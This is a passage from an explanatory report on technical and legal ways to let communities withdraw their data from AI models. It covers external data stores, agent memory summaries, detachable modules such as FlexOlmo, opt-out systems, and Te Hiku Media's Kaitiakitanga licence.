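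When a provider says removal is impossible, a community can therefore ask which record is missing or what the work would cost. If OpenAI still has Whisper's training audio and is asked for a new version without Māori speech, it could say how much that would cost, but not that it is impossible.

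## Systems built so that data can be taken out again

Many obstacles to removal come from decisions a provider makes before training. A provider that expects people to withdraw can keep their data in a store outside the weights, confine it to a detachable part of the model, or leave out the data of everyone who has refused. A community can also hold both the data and the model.

### A store outside the weights

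A chatbot can use a database while it writes an answer. Software searches the database for entries that match the question and adds them to the text the model reads. If the nation let a provider's chatbot use the nation's dictionary this way, and the provider never trained on it, withdrawal would mean closing the connection and deleting any copies.

Most models also learn facts during training, so a fact deleted from a database may remain in the weights. A limited-memory language model is designed to prevent this by learning during training to look up facts in a database instead of recalling them. The database stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "United States, capital, Washington, D.C."

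Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested whether deleting a fact's entry from the database makes the model forget the fact. They used a model with 382 million weights, its public database and twelve small databases of their own. In 12,228 trials, they deleted an entry and every version of it under another name, then asked the model for the fact with the database switched on and off.

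With the database off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of trials. With it on, the rate was 0.7% for the public database but 13.6% for databases that the researchers had filled with paraphrases. For example, after they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the model still found Washington, D.C. in an entry about the seat of government. Before any deletion, the model answered about 33% of the questions on the paraphrase databases correctly, so deletion eliminated fewer than three in five of its correct answers.

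Raeesi and Roed conclude that what gets forgotten depends more on the database's administrator than on the model. If the administrator deletes the nation's entry for a plant remedy but keeps a similar one from a botany textbook, the content is still available. The nation and the provider would still have to agree on a forget set, but the administrator can delete a missed entry later without retraining anything.

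The exact rates depend on the set-up. The software returned the closest entry even when none was a good match, which probably increased the number of surviving answers. The 0.11% is also weaker evidence about the weights than it looks. A model trained to look facts up may do badly without its database even if it has memorised them, and the audit did not include further training, which has revived apparently forgotten answers in other models.

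These models keep facts outside the weights but still learn language in them, which is a more serious limit for the dictionary. If the provider trained one on the nation's example sentences, its weights would encode the verb endings, and deleting entries from the store would not remove them. The store protects a language only if the provider uses the sentences for lookup and never for training.

### Summaries that outlive their source

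Systems that store data can also make new copies of it. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, often save past conversations and write summaries of them. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user deletes a message after the agent has summarised it. The test software stored a message containing an invented secret code, summarised it and then deleted the message. When asked once for the code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave it exactly in 68% of one set of 200 cases and 64% of another. It never produced the code in matched cases where no one had supplied it.

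This is not very surprising, because the "summary" was just the stored messages joined together and still contained the full code. A second experiment is more informative because the complete code appeared nowhere in memory. Its three parts survived in separate records, and the rule for combining them was public. Three models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases. Similarly, an agent that had compiled a grammar note or lesson plan from the dictionary might be able to use it to reconstruct a sentence after the provider had deleted the original entry.

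Recovery fell to zero when the software also deleted every summary based on the deleted message and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining messages. This requires a complete record of the sources used for each summary. Saleh and colleagues had one because they had designed the whole system, and they describe the result as an idealised upper bound.

They also found that a scoring program can miss a leak. In one test, two models appeared never to reveal the code because they put it in the wrong part of their reply, but about three-quarters of the replies contained it. An auditor should therefore read a sample of the replies as well as the scores.

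An assistant's memory can also consist of numbers that the model has calculated from a conversation. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) recorded which numbers came from each exchange, so that software could exclude one exchange on request. The assistant then disclosed fewer deleted answers than one that had only been told to forget. But a statistical attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held the exchange, because the model had calculated the numbers for later exchanges while the deleted one was still in memory. In the same way, text A in the two-weight example changed what the model learned from text C.

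### Modules that a data holder can detach

Sharded training divides the data among separate models. FlexOlmo, a design from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), instead attaches separate modules to one shared model. It is a mixture of experts, a model in which each layer has several parallel parts and a router chooses which ones process each token. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes how data holders contribute to it.

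1. A developer trains a public model on public text. Theirs had 7 billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens.
2. Each data holder downloads this model, adds a module and trains only the module on its own data. Everything inherited from the public model stays frozen.
3. The data holder hands over the module and a list of numbers that helps the router recognise suitable text. It keeps the data.
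4. The developer places all the modules side by side in one model.
5. To withdraw a data holder's contribution, the developer deletes its module and its entry in the router.

Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025) says contributors can deactivate their data "at any time". The table shows what the public model gained from seven modules trained on data such as news, code and academic papers.

| Test | Public model alone | With seven modules |
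|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 80.7 |

Removing only the news module made the model worse at writing news and hardly affected unrelated tasks. But the public model could already write news fairly well. Similarly, if the model could learn the nation's language from public text alone, it could still translate that language after the nation removed its module.

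In the basic design, detaching a module achieves exact unlearning with almost no computation. No other part of the model was trained on that data, so the remaining model is the one that would have existed if the data holder had never joined. The nation could check part of this itself by comparing the shared layers with those of the public model published before it trained its module. If they are identical, the module's training cannot have changed them. Comparing weights cannot normally prove removal, but it works here because the shared weights are older than the contribution.

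As an optional last step, developers can tune the router on public texts that a classifier has selected because they resemble the private data. This raised the average score from 51.3 to 52.4, but it lets the private data influence the router entries of every other module. After a withdrawal, the developer should either tune the router again without the texts selected for that data holder or skip the step. Detaching the nation's module also doesn't remove copies of its sentences from the public text or from other data holders' modules.

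A detached module still contains what it learned. Shi and colleagues gave FlexOlmo the openings of 10,000 documents from its mathematics data and could extract 0.7% of them nearly word for word, compared with 0.1% from a model not trained on that data. They recommend training with differential privacy if the data is sensitive.

Others can also build new modules from published ones. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) converted six of FlexOlmo's modules into smaller versions for their own model. They left out the educational text module because it was not public. A community that wants to be able to withdraw its module should not publish it and should preferably run it on its own server.

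### Designs whose shared parts keep some influence

Freezing the shared layers works for learning facts and language but less well for the later training that teaches a model how to behave. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) therefore let each module's training change some of the shared layers too, then averaged the resulting versions of those layers. This was necessary for some skills. For example, a module for using software tools scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen and 46.4 with some of them unfrozen.

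Adding modules for mathematics, code, tool use and safety one by one raised the overall score from 31.3 to 38.9, 42.3, 46.5 and 49.1. Deleting a module from the finished model would leave its influence in the averaged layers. The developer could avoid this by merging the remaining modules from scratch and retraining the router, which takes little compute. This works only if the developer kept each module's own version of the shared layers, since nobody can recover them from the average.

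With gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), the developer trains everything together in a single run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues designed the method to restrict dangerous abilities, such as knowledge of virology, to trusted users (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). Text on a restricted subject always updates that subject's module and sometimes also updates the shared weights, with a probability of 50% in their test on real data.

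A model's score on a subject is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict that subject equally well, so an ordinary model scores 1. On one category of children's stories, GRAM scored 0.61 with that category's module switched off, while a model that had never trained on the category scored 0.65. Both scores are well above zero because models learn much of the same language from other stories. GRAM also resisted attempts to restore the removed ability with further training about as well as models that had never trained on the data.

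This is good evidence that GRAM can restrict a model's abilities, but GRAM would not satisfy a people that objects to any use of its data, because the data helped to train the shared weights. It may still be useful where a provider cannot find every copy of the data, because when only part of the restricted text was labelled, GRAM removed the abilities far more effectively than filtering out the labelled text did.

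### Deleting a key

*Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes MUNKEY, an image classifier with a memory that has one entry for each training image. Each entry contains a key, which here is a numerical description of the image rather than an encryption key, and a set of learned numbers meant to hold whatever is specific to that image. When the classifier receives a new image, it finds the most similar keys and uses their entries to help choose a label. To make the classifier forget a training image, the developer deletes its entry.

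On a collection of skin disease images, MUNKEY deleted data almost instantly, while other methods took between 23 seconds and five minutes. After a random 10% of the images were removed, MUNKEY's accuracy and membership inference results differed from those of a retrained version by 1.27 points on average. The best competing method differed from its own retrained model by 2.93 points. With 2% removed, the two gaps were almost the same, at 1.57 and 1.61 points.

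The classifier's shared weights also trained on every image. Laguna and colleagues found almost no sign of individual images in those weights, but they say the design encourages this separation without guaranteeing it. They did not test language. A verb ending that appears in thousands of sentences would probably not stay in the entries for those sentences, because shared weights learn general patterns of this kind.

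*TrustErase* (Hendrix, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses matrices called passports as keys. During training, an image model learns to behave as if it had forgotten a chosen category whenever the matching passport is in place. An authority that holds the private parts of the calculation can later check which passport a released model contains. This lets an outsider confirm that the provider has applied the promised setting. But the setting only suppresses what the model learned about the category, because the weights that all the passports share were trained on the full dataset, including that category.

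### Refusals honoured before training

The surest way to keep data out of a model is not to train on it. The developers of Apertus, the Swiss open model, apply a website's refusal of AI crawlers to older crawls too. A nation can therefore keep its pages out of the model's training data by changing its website's settings before training, without negotiating with anyone.

Only whoever controls a website can refuse the use of its data for training. If a university hosts the nation's dictionary, for example, the university has to change the settings. For requests about personal data that arrive after training, the Apertus developers offer a filter for the model's outputs and advise users to download an updated version every six months. The filter suppresses the data without removing it from the model, and it relies on each user to install it.

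BigCode, an open research collaboration led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, lets individual developers check whether their work is in The Stack, its collection of openly licensed program code. This search, a working example of membership access, uses the developer's username on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers who find their work can then ask BigCode to remove it.

BigCode removes the code from the next version of The Stack. Anyone who downloads the collection must agree to switch to the newest version, so a removal should in principle reach other people's copies, but BigCode has no easy way to check that it does.

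Opt-out requests do not change models that are already trained. Before training StarCoder, a model released with open weights in 2023, BigCode excluded the code of people who had opted out. A later request could affect new versions of the collection and new models, but not the StarCoder weights that people had already downloaded. Other developers also train on the collection, as Roland and colleagues did in their tests of GRAM, and a request made now cannot change those models either.

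Both projects put the work on the person who objects. A programmer has to know that The Stack exists and look herself up, and a website owner has to block the crawlers before the model's developers prepare their data. A provider that followed the standard of free, prior and informed consent would instead leave Indigenous data out until the people concerned had said yes.

### Te Hiku Media and the Kaitiakitanga licence

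In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted speech recognition software to help transcribe its large archive of recordings of native speakers. It invited Māori speakers to read phrases aloud through a website, and about 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used these recordings to train its own recogniser instead of giving them to a technology company.

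Te Hiku shares data and software under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori concept of guardianship. It considers itself the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Outsiders need its permission to use them. They must also respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers agreed to and pass any benefits back to Māori. Standard open licences let anyone use the material without asking, and typically cannot be revoked for people who have already received it.

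Te Hiku, which describes the licence as a work in progress, gives permission case by case, so it can refuse a request, set an end date or decline to renew. The terms agreed with each user determine whether it can end a permission early and what then happens to a model trained on the recordings. To make withdrawal effective, an agreement would have to require the user to delete the recordings and destroy or retrain any model built from them, because the user might otherwise return every recording and keep the model.

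Te Hiku could sue a user who had accepted the terms and broken them. It would probably have to rely on copyright to sue someone who had copied the recordings without accepting the terms. Suing a foreign technology company would also be expensive.

Keeping the recordings and the model on its own computers, which OCAP calls possession, gives Te Hiku more practical control than the licence does. If outsiders can only send audio to the recogniser and receive a transcript, Te Hiku can cut them off without going to court. The licence is still useful for agreements with people Te Hiku trusts.

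Individual speakers may still want to withdraw their recordings from a model that their own community controls. Te Hiku would face the same technical problem as any provider, but on a much smaller scale. It knows who made each recording if it has kept records, and retraining on a few hundred hours of speech costs very little compared with retraining a frontier model. But if a community builds its recogniser on someone else's pretrained model, it also inherits whatever that model learned from data taken without consent.

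### Scoring the designs

The table compares the four designs with the requirements for verifiable removal. "No" means that the provider would have to add the safeguard separately.

| Requirement | Outside store | Detachable modules | Refusals before training | Community-held model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed forget set and meaning of removal | Partly, the administrator decides which entries match | Partly, copies elsewhere are not included | Partly, only by website or username | Yes, under the community's own rules |
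| Record of where texts came from | Yes, if it includes summaries | Yes, for each module | Yes, by web address or username | Yes, if the community keeps one |
| Commitment to the complete dataset | No | No | Partly, if the dataset is public | No |
| Documented starting weights | No | Yes, the public model | Only if training starts afresh | Only if the community knows what it built on |
| Fixed program and verifiable choice of batches | No | No | No | No |
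| Signed record of every update | No | No | No | No |
| Removal by design | Yes, for entries never used in training | Yes, if the shared layers stay frozen | No, only later models change | By retraining or switching off |
| Auditor's access to the data | Yes, through a search of the store | If each data holder agrees | Yes, if the dataset is public | If the community agrees |
| Proof that users reach the audited model | No | No | No | The community knows which model it runs |

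None of the designs includes a signed record of training, but some need one less than others. A provider that deletes a data store it never used for training, or a module attached to frozen layers, does not have to prove that it retrained the model. It would still have to show that it did not secretly train on the store's entries or keep a copy of the module.

The missing safeguards matter most when someone refuses consent before training. A website owner can see that her site blocks crawlers, but without a public dataset or a signed record, she has to trust that the developer left her pages out.

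### Weaker models, small communities and data already taken

The evidence so far suggests that these designs make models modestly worse. In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo scored an average of 47.8. A model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much. Modular models can also need more computation to run. One version of FlexOlmo needed 2.5 times as much to produce an answer as an ordinary model from the same family. All these models are far smaller than frontier models, so the size of these drawbacks at that scale is unknown.

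The burden on small communities is a stronger objection. Danish Foundation Models, a project that builds open models for Danish, adopted FlexOlmo because hospitals and public bodies often cannot share their data. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), combining many full-size modules would have made a model too large for the project's partners to run on their computers. FlexMoRE's smaller modules largely solve this problem. The best version scored 47.18 with 10.75 billion weights, compared with 45.46 for the full-size modules with 33.27 billion.

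Small languages also have little text to train on. The smallest of FlexOlmo's private datasets had 9.9 billion tokens, about 33,000 times as many as a dictionary with 300,000 tokens of examples. The developer would have to train a module on the dictionary many times over, and the module would probably memorise much of it. When Shi and colleagues trained a model on a small dataset 100 times over, they could extract 60% of the documents. For most dictionaries, a store that the model retrieves text from is more realistic than a module.

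Staff may be a bigger obstacle than money. At the chip prices assumed earlier, training a FlexOlmo module on 50 billion tokens would cost roughly $3,000 to $4,000, but the nation would also need people who can train it, run a server and negotiate licences. The Algonquian dictionary project did not even have time to answer requests for permission. A provider that wants a community's data could pay for this work and let the community choose who does it.

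None of these designs removes data from models that already exist. Te Hiku can refuse to license its recordings, but OpenAI has already trained Whisper on Māori speech from the web. A developer that built a modular system on top of such a model could detach the added modules but could not remove what the underlying model had already learned.
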